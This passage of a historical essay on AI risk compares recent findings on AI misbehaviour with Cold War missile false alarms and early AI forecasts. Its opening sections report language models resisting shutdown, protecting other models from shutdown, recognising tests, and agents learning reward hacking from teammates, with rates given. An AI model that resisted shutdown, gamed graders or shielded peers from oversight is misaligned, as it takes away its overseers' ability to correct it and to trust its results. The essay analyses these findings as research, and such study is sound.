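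Critics also object that researchers staged these tests. No one could have come to harm, and the models may have treated the shutdown as part of a puzzle. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply at once, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The version with an advance warning produced far fewer failures, but Gemini's reasoning raised this possibility in 89 percent of them. Thorstad adds that Schlatter's study used only one task and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

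These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from a model's behaviour in a mathematics quiz, but they also weaken the reassuring results. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could treat a choice between the user and the grader as a test, and then side with the user. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there may be as poor a guide to real use as its bad behaviour.

Researchers at the University of California found that models acted to protect other models from shutdown, as Fortune (2026) reported in April. This result fits neither a drive to survive nor a drive to finish the task. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing patterns from human writing, in which people protect one another, or that "something resembling AI solidarity" might be involved. The first explanation assumes less and seems more likely. It would still have surprised McCarthy,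 who expected machines to have human motives only if somebody deliberately programmed them in.

### What Samuel could still answer

Samuel could reply, correctly, that everything these models do still derives from human decisions, because people chose the text, the tasks and the graders. Those decisions also affect how much the models cheat. AISI found no clear trend for more capable models to cheat more, and concluded that developers' training techniques have a substantial effect. The differences between Gray Swan's models support the same conclusion. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. Cheating is evidently not an inevitable result of intelligence, and companies can reduce it.

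But choosing a model's training gives much less control than writing a program's rules. When Samuel's program valued pieces wrongly, he could find the number and change it. A company whose model cheats has to adjust the rewards, train again and measure what happens, and Google's accident shows that the cheating can become harder to notice instead of rarer. Højmark and colleagues add that a model that correctly anticipates its grader gets full marks, so the training has nothing to penalise, even if the model would behave differently under another grader.

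Models also pick up behaviour after their makers have finished building them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see any other agent's work. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent did. On a new problem where no teammate's work was visible, 70 percent of these agents cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record. This is consistent with Samuel's rule that nothing comes out of a machine which has not been put in, although the input here came from another machine.

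His answer therefore settles who is responsible and gives developers a good reason to keep working on the training. But it gives little assurance to someone about to rely on a particular machine, who needs to know what that machine will do. Even a cheating rate of 0.8 percent would mean 8,000 cases in a million tasks. The rate in everyday work may well be lower, since testers design their scenarios to reveal cheating, but the owner would have to measure it, because nobody can work it out from the instructions.

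## Can people intervene in time?

People who can't predict what a machine will do may still be able to stop it, which is why nuclear planners kept a person between the warning computers and the weapons. Wiener doubted that this would help if a machine acted faster than its operators could understand it. Missile warning provides a long record of people trying to intervene in time. Between 1960 and 1983, American and Soviet systems repeatedly gave false warnings of attack, and officers had minutes to find out what was wrong.

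### Fifteen minutes' notice

The first American system was the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with radar stations at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England. Thule began work in the autumn of 1960, Clear in 1961 and Fylingdales in 1963. At Thule and Clear it worked in four steps:

1. Scanning radars, with reflectors 400 feet wide, sent out two fan-shaped beams, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and one at 7 degrees.
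2. A missile climbing out of the Soviet Union would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and the radar would measure its position, course and speed.
3. A computer used these measurements to estimate the missile's path and predict where it would land, to within about 300 miles.
4. The station sent the result to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command in Colorado, which passed it to the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon.

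A Soviet missile would have taken between 33 and 46 minutes to reach the United States. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force study, gives the warning time as 15 to 37 minutes. According to Wainstein and colleagues, the bombers on alert could all take off in as little as 11 minutes. With the shortest warning, their commander had about four minutes to decide whether to send them up, though he could call them back after takeoff.

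Later systems gave more warning of some missiles and less of others. Satellites that detected the heat of a launch gave 25 to 30 minutes' notice of missiles from Soviet territory. But submarines could fire from just off the coast, and the radars that the Air Force set up in the late 1960s to detect those missiles gave only three to seven minutes.

### The Moon and the dead telephone lines

On 5 October 1960, days after Thule began operating, its radar picked up the rising Moon and set off the highest level of alarm at NORAD. Ray reports that an echo appeared in the lower fan and took 20 minutes to reach the upper fan, far too long for a missile. The computer also predicted no point of impact, so the officers treated the alarm as false.

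Popular accounts are more dramatic than the two official histories. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, describes signals of a massive attack, with a certainty of 99.9 percent. A 1962 newspaper report mentions a signal of only one missile. Neither official history records how many minutes the officers took to decide.

The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere, but evidently nobody had considered echoes from the Moon. Engineers filtered those out, and then had to deal with false alarms from vehicles driving near the antennas and from satellites and their fragments. They corrected each fault after it appeared, and until then the only protection was an officer who could see that a warning didn't make sense.

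In November 1961 officers at Strategic Air Command had to judge whether a loss of communications meant an attack. Fryklund (1962) described the incident in *4-Minute Nightmare*, published in the Washington Star. At 5 a.m. lights at the command's headquarters near Omaha showed that something had gone wrong with BMEWS, the early-warning radar system, and the officers found that their lines to NORAD were dead. An attacker might well destroy the radars first, and the circuits had backups so that they would not all fail together. General Thomas Power ordered the bombers on alert to taxi to their runways. The lines came back after slightly more than four minutes. Power let the bombers continue as a precaution, and half of the force was ready to take off 12½ minutes after his order.

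Fryklund reported that the backup lines all ran together at one point, where the fault occurred. Disaster-Wise (2014), a blog, dates the event to 24 November and attributes it to a telephone technician's mistake.

Accounts also differ on what reassured the officers. Fryklund attributes it to the return of the lines. Disaster-Wise mentions short-wave radio, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* credits a bomber in direct contact with one of the radar stations. Power had some reason to doubt an attack from the start, because intelligence had reported no Soviet preparations. But the United States and the Soviet Union were in a crisis over Berlin, so he could not rule one out.

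### Training data and a failed chip

By 1979 NORAD was combining reports from satellites and radars on a network of computers. At 4 a.m. on 3 October, Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, joined a conference call about a reported submarine-launched missile that was predicted to land in the sea off Oregon. One radar on the West Coast had reported it "with high confidence", but the object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told his superior that it was chilling to wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The officer in charge at the Pentagon decided against a higher alert because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing.

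The alarm of 9 November 1979 was much more convincing, because the data came from a simulation of a Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. NORAD recognised the error because the satellites and radars had detected no launches. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* states that this took three minutes, while the National Security Archive says eight.

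The alarm occurred when output from test software running on NORAD's computers somehow reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure exactly. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was turned down for lack of funds. After the alarm it got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

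The best-known story about these alarms is also the least certain. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning and reported first 250 missiles, then 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski and placed it in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980.

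On that June night a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and moments later it showed 200. In less than two minutes the command ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, the screen showed 2,020 missiles after six minutes, false numbers also appeared at the Pentagon after 12 minutes, and the officers ended their emergency conference after 32 minutes.

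They had known much sooner that something was wrong. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (October 1980) reported to the Senate that every command post had rejected the data within minutes. The posts did so because the satellites and radars showed no missiles, the numbers didn't follow a pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

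The cause was a 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers could not see the false numbers it was sending. Engineers installed a program to catch the fault, but it failed on 6 June, when the false numbers returned and bomber crews started their engines again.

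### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. He told them it was false, although he later said he was far from certain. He thought a real attack would involve many more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground radars then picked up nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

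The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) claims that only Petrov's doubts stopped a Soviet launch. That goes too far, because Petrov could report an attack but could not order a reply, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done. But they might well have believed him. According to a declassified American review quoted by The World, Soviet leaders thought the United States might be seeking the ability to strike first. Petrov also had less evidence than the Americans had in 1980, since he relied mostly on his idea of how a war would begin. If American planners had intended to start with a few missiles, the same reasoning would have misled him.

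### Why almost every alarm is false

Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979 that officers called because of a possible threat to North America. Suppose, for illustration, that this rate continued for a century, that the chance of a real attack was 1 in 100 each year, and that the system would detect 99 percent of attacks. There would be about 7,800 false alarms and one attack over the century, so the chance that any given alarm was real would be about 1 in 7,900.

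Officers took only a few alarms to the next stage, a threat assessment conference with senior commanders. Hart and Goldwater list four such conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, a rate of about 267 a century. On the same assumptions, about 1 in 270 of the alarms that reached this stage would be real.

Further evidence should change this figure according to Bayes's rule, which multiplies the odds of an attack by how many times more likely the evidence is in a real attack than in a false alarm. Suppose a second, independent sensor would confirm 99 percent of real attacks but only 1 in 1,000 false alarms. Its confirmation would be 990 times more likely in a real attack, so odds of about 1 to 270 would become 990 to 270, a probability of about 79 percent.

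| What the officers know | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| It is an ordinary day with no alarm yet | 1 in 36,500 |
| A sensor has reported a possible threat | about 1 in 7,900 |
| They have called a threat assessment conference | about 1 in 270 |
| A second sensor confirms the attack | about 79 percent |
| A second sensor should see the attack but does not | about 1 in 27,000 |

The second sensor makes far more difference than the first, so the Americans wanted both satellites, which detect heat, and radars, which detect solid objects. But the calculation works only if the two sensors can't fail for the same reason. In 1961 officers thought their communication lines were independent, but a failure at a single point cut all of them.

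The estimated chance of an attack before any alarm matters just as much. If a severe crisis had already put that chance at 1 in 100 for the day, a threat assessment conference alone would raise the estimate to about 58 percent. An alarm caused by the Moon or a bad chip would still be false, but officers would have much better reason to believe it than on a quiet day.

The calculation also shows how experience can mislead. Between January 1979 and June 1980 officers called 147 conferences about possible threats. An officer who dismissed every one without looking at the screen would have been right each time, but he would also have dismissed a real attack. The record is therefore evidence that officers could reject false alarms, but not that they would have recognised a real attack, because none occurred.

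There is some evidence that frequent false alarms wore down attention. The DEW Line was a chain of radars across the Arctic that watched for bombers. In a 1958 test of the line, one type of radar gave as many as four false alarms a minute, and Wainstein and colleagues report that its operators lost confidence in it. In June 1980 Brown told Carter that he was determined to keep repeated false alarms from making people ignore a real one.

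### Judgment, time and a second source

Hart and Goldwater thought the safeguards had worked and the country had never been close to nuclear war. The electronics had produced false information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it". Brown also trusted human judgment. He expected other malfunctions to cause more false alerts, but assured Carter that nobody would take an irreversible step because of one.

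The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, was less confident. He pointed out that a false alarm might have coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis, and that officials might then have launched the bombers or done something worse. He also thought that by blaming a cheap chip or a careless operator, officials avoided asking whether they had designed the warning system badly.

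Both readings fit the events, but the second better explains why people succeeded. In October 1979, November 1979 and June 1980, officers rejected the alarms largely because they could check them against another source. Power had no such source in 1961 and didn't detect the error, so he prepared for war until the lines came back. His order did no harm because it was easy to reverse. Bombers, unlike missiles, gave him a useful option between doing nothing and starting a war.

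Having enough time also helped officers catch the mistake. If NORAD needed eight minutes to reach its conclusion in November 1979, that was longer than the three to seven minutes' notice that coastal radars gave of a submarine's missiles. With so little notice, the officers would have had to act before finding the mistake. Wiener's worry about speed seems right for the shortest warnings, even though these computers did not learn and their mistakes were very simple.

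Officers were also less free to use their judgment than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. Until June 1980 the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack, so he was carrying out a rule much as a computer would. After that, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. This gave him the reason he needed to doubt the screen and the permission he needed to act on that doubt. Hart and Goldwater still asked whether training gave officers the right balance between checklists and judgment. They also wondered whether a crew busy tracing false data could have coped with a real attack that followed it.

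The clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks because if an officer had failed badly enough to start a full nuclear war, very few people would be left to study his mistake. Anyone who examines the history of false alarms is therefore likely to find that people stopped them all, whether the safeguards were excellent or people were just lucky.

### What governments have promised

Several nuclear states have since promised to keep people in control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to maintaining human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either statement.

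These promises rule out a machine like Kahn's, which would retaliate without a human decision. But they are statements of policy, and no outsider can inspect a country's command system to check that the country keeps them. They also set no minimum time for the decision, so a president who launches within a few minutes, relying on information assembled by computers, still satisfies the promise of human control. Launch on warning had been part of American strategy since the late 1970s, and the National Security Archive (2019) found that successive administrations had kept the option of a prompt launch despite criticism that it could lead to an accidental war.

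The three Western governments' promise is stronger on this point than Biden and Xi's because it also covers the information behind the decision. In June 1980 people had full control of the bombers, but NORAD's officers could not see the numbers their own equipment was sending out. They needed a screen showing the outgoing message, and NORAD added one after the second alarm.

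## How the forecasts of timing turned out

It could take decades to show that a forecast about thinking machines was wrong, whereas officers could expose a false missile warning within minutes. Enough time has now passed to check most of the dates that people gave between 1957 and 1972. Several were wrong by thirty years or more, but a few held up well. Some of the famous ones look different in their original context.

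### Two forecasts about chess

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. He and Allen Newell had prepared the talk together, and it was printed as Simon (1958). According to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, the prediction made an exception in case the rules barred computers from competing. The exception never mattered, because the strongest programs were still well below master level in 1968. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the date Simon and Newell had given.

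Wiener's friends made a much better forecast about chess. In 1960, he reported their prediction that programs would reach master level in 10 to 25 years, or between 1970 and 1985. According to *ComputerChess History*, the best computers were playing at that level in the early 1980s. Master level was an easier target than beating the world champion, which took computers about fifteen more years. Wiener's friends also gave a range, which allowed for their uncertainty about how hard the problem was.

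Early AI researchers cared about chess because they believed that whoever understood the essence of great chess would understand the core of human thought, according to a history of the field quoted in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016). But Deep Blue won largely by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it could only play chess. So even if a machine had become chess champion by 1967, as Simon and Newell predicted, that would have been little evidence of when machines would do other kinds of work.

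### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant it that way, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of problems and providing face-to-face services.

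Comparative advantage doesn't make the forecast correct, however, because it concerns how to divide work, not who is able to do it. Suppose a machine processes 50 invoices an hour to a clerk's 5, and digs two trenches a day to a labourer's one. The machine is better at both jobs, but a firm with few machines will use them for invoices and leave the trenches to people. Simon's passage is therefore consistent with machines being able to do everything, as he wrote they would be. He was wrong about 1980, and even in 2026 no machine can do every job that people do. The context does show that he didn't expect mass idleness, although the short quotation might suggest he did.

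### Licklider's interim

J. C. R. Licklider was more careful about dates. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he compared people and computers to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can survive without the other. He expected people to set the goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work in between. In 1957 he had kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. He spent hours plotting graphs he could then understand at a glance.

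Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to be permanent, and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He cited a study group on the Air Force's research problems, which had estimated that AI would not enable machines alone to do much thinking or problem solving of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500."

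The study group was right about the earliest date it had given. In June 1980 a faulty chip caused the computers that warned of missile attack to report 2,020 missiles, and officers had to judge whether the attack was real. Licklider's own range of 10 to 500 years was also right, but it was so wide that it could hardly have been wrong, and it gave nobody a reason to prepare by any particular time.

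Licklider was more precise about a "thinking center", a shared computer with some of the functions of a library, which he expected in 10 or 15 years. He imagined a network of such centres connected by fast lines. ARPA connected the first computers of its network in 1969, so the forecast was good. But Licklider had run ARPA's computing office in the meantime, with a budget he could use to help make the forecast come true.

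### RAND's panel of 1964

RAND tried to forecast more systematically. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. Gordon and Helmer divided the participants into six panels and sent each panel four questionnaires, roughly two months apart. Between rounds they told the members how opinion was divided and asked those who disagreed with the majority for their reasons. The members never met, so nobody could sway the others by being eloquent or famous.

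The automation panel first considered when computers would become the most significant intelligences on Earth. The answers varied so widely that the organisers instead asked when a machine would be able to comprehend a standard IQ test and score above 150. The median answer was 1995. For the last round, the organisers explained that "comprehend" meant only that the machine could respond to printed questions. The median answer then moved to 1990, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1984 to 2000.

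No machine could take a general test of that kind until the language models of the 2020s, so the middle answer was at least thirty years early. A quarter of the panel had expected the machine after 2000, and those members were right. The panel's answers also fell in an unusually narrow range. Across all the subjects in the study, Gordon and Helmer found that the middle half of the answers typically ran from two-thirds to five-thirds of the time to the middle date. For an event 26 years away, that would be about 1981 to 2007. The panel's narrower range may partly reflect the new wording, which made the question clearer but also replaced it with an easier one. The sample was also small, since each panel returned only 14 or 15 questionnaires a round.

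Two of the panels' other forecasts are relevant to machine takeover. The automation panel expected widespread automatic decision-making in industrial and national planning by 1979. This is hard to score because planners used computers heavily but still made the decisions. The panel on war put the chance of a major war within ten years at 10 percent and attributed about a ninth of that risk to inadvertence, which implies roughly a 1 percent chance of an accidental major war by 1974. No such war occurred, but that was the expected outcome whether the true chance was 1 percent or zero.

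These experts also made mistakes about subjects other than AI. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, credits them with foreseeing artificial organs and automatic translators, but they also expected the world's population to reach 8 billion by 2100, and it was already 7.8 billion by 2020. Helmer (1967), in *Prospects of Technological Progress*, called a permanent colony on the Moon by 2000 virtually certain, but there is still no colony. He thought it only very probable that intelligent machines would be working as effective collaborators of scientists by then, and this happened about 25 years late.

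### The scores

I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky also gave dates, which Muehlhauser traced to their original sources. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for a machine that could design its own successor, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to 1994, give or take ten years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

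| Forecast | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any human work | 1980 | Not by 1980, and not for every job by 2026 |
| Air Force study group, cited in 1960: machines alone do much thinking of military significance | Not before 1980 | Correct |
| Wiener's friends, 1960: chess at master level | 1970 to 1985 | Early 1980s |
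| Good, 1962: a machine starts an explosion by designing better ones | 1978 | Not by then |
| RAND's panel, 1964: a machine scores above 150 on an IQ test | 1990 | Not before the 2020s |
| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved | About 1997 | Not by then |
| Michie's poll, 1972: a computing system with adult human intelligence | 2022 | Not by 2022, arguable in 2026 |

### Were they all wildly optimistic?

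The table partly supports the common story that AI researchers have promised human-level machines in twenty years ever since the field began. The forecasts by Simon, Newell, Good and Minsky were all far too early. McCarthy may once have been too optimistic as well. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy had founded his Stanford project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977, however, McCarthy was telling a reporter that the job needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that the Einsteins had to come first.

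The most extreme quotation is probably unreliable. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would arrive in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could travel around the Moon for months, although the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

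The 1972 poll is better evidence of what ordinary researchers thought. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27 percent of respondents expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50. The largest group chose the most cautious answer, and they were right. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer was fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys, where it was usually thirty to forty. She also found only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in a collection that researchers use, compared with 63 in the poll. Most of the eleven were public statements, and people who make public statements tend to be more optimistic than survey respondents.

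The poll can't show what the same people would have said in 1960, because by 1972 they had seen many projects fail. In 1964, RAND's panel, which also answered questionnaires in private, predicted that its machine was only 26 years away. The two groups answered different questions, but the comparison suggests that optimism was fairly widespread in the early 1960s and then faded. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), Moravec wrote that human performance in most areas seemed as elusive as ever after thirty years of effort.

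The early optimists had evidence. Licklider reported that a program was proving theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, and making similar mistakes. Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, remarks that such results must have felt like rapid progress. A person who can prove theorems can usually follow a conversation and find the way to the shops, so it was natural to expect a machine would soon do those things too.

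### The man who asked for Fermat

Paul Armer of RAND, who collected dismissals of intelligent machines, reported a sceptic who would not accept that machines think until one proved Fermat's last theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat said in the 1630s that he had a proof, but nobody found one until Andrew Wiles did in 1994, so no mathematician alive in 1960 had met the sceptic's standard either.

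In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. They were formalising a known result, which means rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check every step. This is hard because a published proof leaves out many steps that experts can fill in. But human mathematicians had already proved the theorem, and the sceptic could fairly have said that the machines were copying somebody else's answer.

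He could not have said that about the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. It implies that a standard formula for counting the primes below a given number is never wrong by much more than that number's square root. For example, there are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the formula misses by about 3,100, while the square root of ten billion is 100,000. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude had no human proof to follow. Alpöge guided the approach, but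 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

A month earlier, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the company's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof on 26 October, with a version in Lean.

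The sceptic had asked for a proof of one particular theorem, but if he wanted a machine to settle any famous unsolved problem, one has now done so, 66 years later. That result doesn't settle whether machines think, because he never explained why a proof would show that. He also set no date, which gave him an advantage over Simon, whose forecast could be proved wrong once its deadline passed. Someone who says "not until" or "never" looks right for as long as nothing happens.

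### What a missed date counts against

Good based his date of 1978 on an argument from evolution. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were in human form. He concluded that the main problem might be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much, but going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. The passing of 1978 counted against his estimate of how soon people could build the lizard-level machine, but it had almost no bearing on his argument about what would happen once a machine could design a better one, because that argument contains no date.

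Most people can't check such arguments themselves, however, so they can reasonably look at the forecaster's record. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be careful, with 60 percent of his forecasts coming true on time, or careless, with 10 percent. A careful forecaster would have about a 6 percent chance (0.4³) of missing three times in a row, and a careless one about a 73 percent chance (0.9³). After three misses, the listener should think there is only about an 8 percent chance that the forecaster is careful.

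It is a mistake to be equally skeptical of everyone who talks about human-level AI. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts seemed to discuss it as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the field's failed promises. Their caution about making promises probably also left fewer people thinking about what to do if such machines arrived. Most of the failed forecasts had been promises of progress rather than warnings. Wiener had put no date on the danger he described in 1960, but a reader in 1975 tired of hearing about thinking machines could easily have dismissed him along with Simon.

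## Recurring errors in the experts' judgment of risk

By 1981 Arthur Samuel thought that events had answered Wiener's warning. In a file dated 3 March 1981, he drafted comments on *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener saw no great harm in computers. Samuel found the paper level-headed on the whole, but he thought Wiener had been calm partly because of a mistaken belief that the computer's "spatial inferiority" to the brain would always severely limit what it could do.

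Samuel wrote that computers had since become faster, more complex, more reliable and much cheaper, and that engineers expected to fit a million circuit elements on a chip one centimetre square. He added that storing and processing information, which Wiener had thought beyond computers, had become their main use, while the automatic factory Wiener had expected still did not fully exist.

Samuel then turned to Wiener's later papers and called it an irony of fate that Wiener had died before seeing that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers would do so much for human progress.

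Samuel had just shown how badly a judgment based on the machines of 1952 could age, but he then judged Wiener's fears by the machines of 1981. Wiener had warned in 1960 about machines that learn and that act too fast for people to interfere. Very few learning machines were doing important work in 1981, so nobody could yet say how they would behave in that role. Samuel excused Wiener for not foreseeing thirty years of progress in electronics. He could claim the same excuse, but since he knew how hard such progress is to foresee, he should have said that Wiener's fears were not yet justified instead of calling them "unjustified".

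Samuel was also wrong about how Wiener's views had developed, claiming that Wiener was sensible in 1952 and became obsessed later. Wiener had already warned in a 1949 essay for the New York Times, part of which Vice reprinted, that people given great power are "more likely to use it stupidly than to use it intelligently". Samuel could hardly have seen the essay, which was then unpublished, but he could have known that Wiener had stopped relying on the limits of hardware. In a 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said that a machine that once would have had to be as big as the Empire State Building could now fit into a rather small room.

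### Judging future machines by present ones

Several people at the time avoided this mistake by looking at how fast computers were changing. In the RAND paper *The Computer in Your Future*, Ware (1967) expected small, cheap computers that would accept ordinary language, and thought a cable might bring video, newspapers and computing into every home. He predicted that everyone except people retiring before 1972 would need constant retraining.

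Paul Armer, who had moved from RAND to Stanford, told a congressional panel in 1970 that the electronic parts of computers became ten times faster about every four years, and that raw computing power became ten times cheaper over the same period. The magazine Computers and People reprinted the talk in 1975. At that pace, computers would improve about 18-million-fold between 1952 and 1981, so an argument that depended on the hardware of 1952 was unlikely to last.

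Extrapolating from trends can also mislead. Armer noted that people travel at about 4 miles an hour on foot, 40 by car and over 400 by jet, and he thought another tenfold increase might be only 10 to 15 years away, but airliners still fly at less than 600 miles an hour. Forecasts also depend on what the trend measures. Armer cited a forecast that the cost of doing a fixed task on a computer would fall by 25 percent a year, making it about 18 times cheaper after a decade. At his own rate, raw computing power would become about 300 times cheaper over the same period, but users also had to pay for the mechanical equipment that handled input and output.

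A reader can check for this error by identifying the limit an argument relies on, finding out how fast it is changing, and asking whether the conclusion would still hold after a thousandfold change. Wiener's 1952 reassurance would not hold after such a change, but his 1960 warning would, because faster machines leave people even less time to step in.

### Comforting phrases and missing motives

People who often tell the public that machines do only what they are told may come to believe that this makes machines safe, though the evidence for this is weak. Armer admitted that he had once made such claims himself, but Hartree and Samuel seem to have believed them from the start.

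Burton Squires examined the remark more carefully in July 1966, in comments reproduced on the blog page *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy* (2020). He called it "essentially true" but "practically false", because it ignores a computer's speed and the complexity of the problems it can handle. He compared it to saying that a car won't take you anywhere you can't walk. A car is about 15 times as fast as a walker, but a computer was about a million times as fast as paper and pencil. Squires found the remark inadequate even though he held that a computer was a machine and not a living being.

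The claim that a computer does only what people tell it to do is no reason to expect that it won't cause a disaster. If a computer had launched missiles at the rising Moon, it would still have been following people's instructions.

Some experts also assumed that a machine could be dangerous only if it intended harm. Samuel did so in 1960, when he replied to Wiener that a machine has no will, and Wiener himself had found the same point reassuring in 1952. But in Wiener's 1960 example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles, even though it has no will.

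One can check for this error by trying to describe the accident without giving the machine a motive. This is easy for the alarm of June 1980, when a chip replaced some zeros with 2s. It is much harder for I. J. Good's machine, which flatters its operators and later has its critics imprisoned, because one has to explain why it would do that. McCarthy's machine, which controls its designer to get a button pressed, offers one possible explanation. Denying that machines have human feelings answers Good's story only if it also rules out explanations like McCarthy's.

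### A person in the room

Planners often treated the presence of an officer as proof that people were in control, even when he had only minutes to decide and a rule telling him what to do. Clark (1975), in the same issue of Computers and People, retold a story about a military installation that had used one program for three years. When someone tried the program on a new computer, errors appeared, and the man sent to investigate reported, "Sorry, general, three years of wrong answers!" Clark did not name the installation, and the story may have been exaggerated in retelling. But it is easy to believe that people can receive wrong answers for years without noticing if they have nothing to compare them with.

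Armer did not make this mistake about managers. He had seen executives who knew they were technologically out of date and no longer controlled the organisations they ran. He called this the Paul Principle. A person may rise to run a company's computing department because he is good at the work, but running it leaves him no time to keep up. Eventually he can't do the job he once did well, though he keeps his title.

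An organisation can measure a person's control over a machine by planting errors in its output without warning him, then counting how often he catches them in the time he would have in real use. NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 was an accidental test of this kind, and the officers caught the error because they had other sensors to check.

### Waiting without a trigger

Neither McCarthy's letter nor the statement signed at Lake Como named an event that would end the wait.

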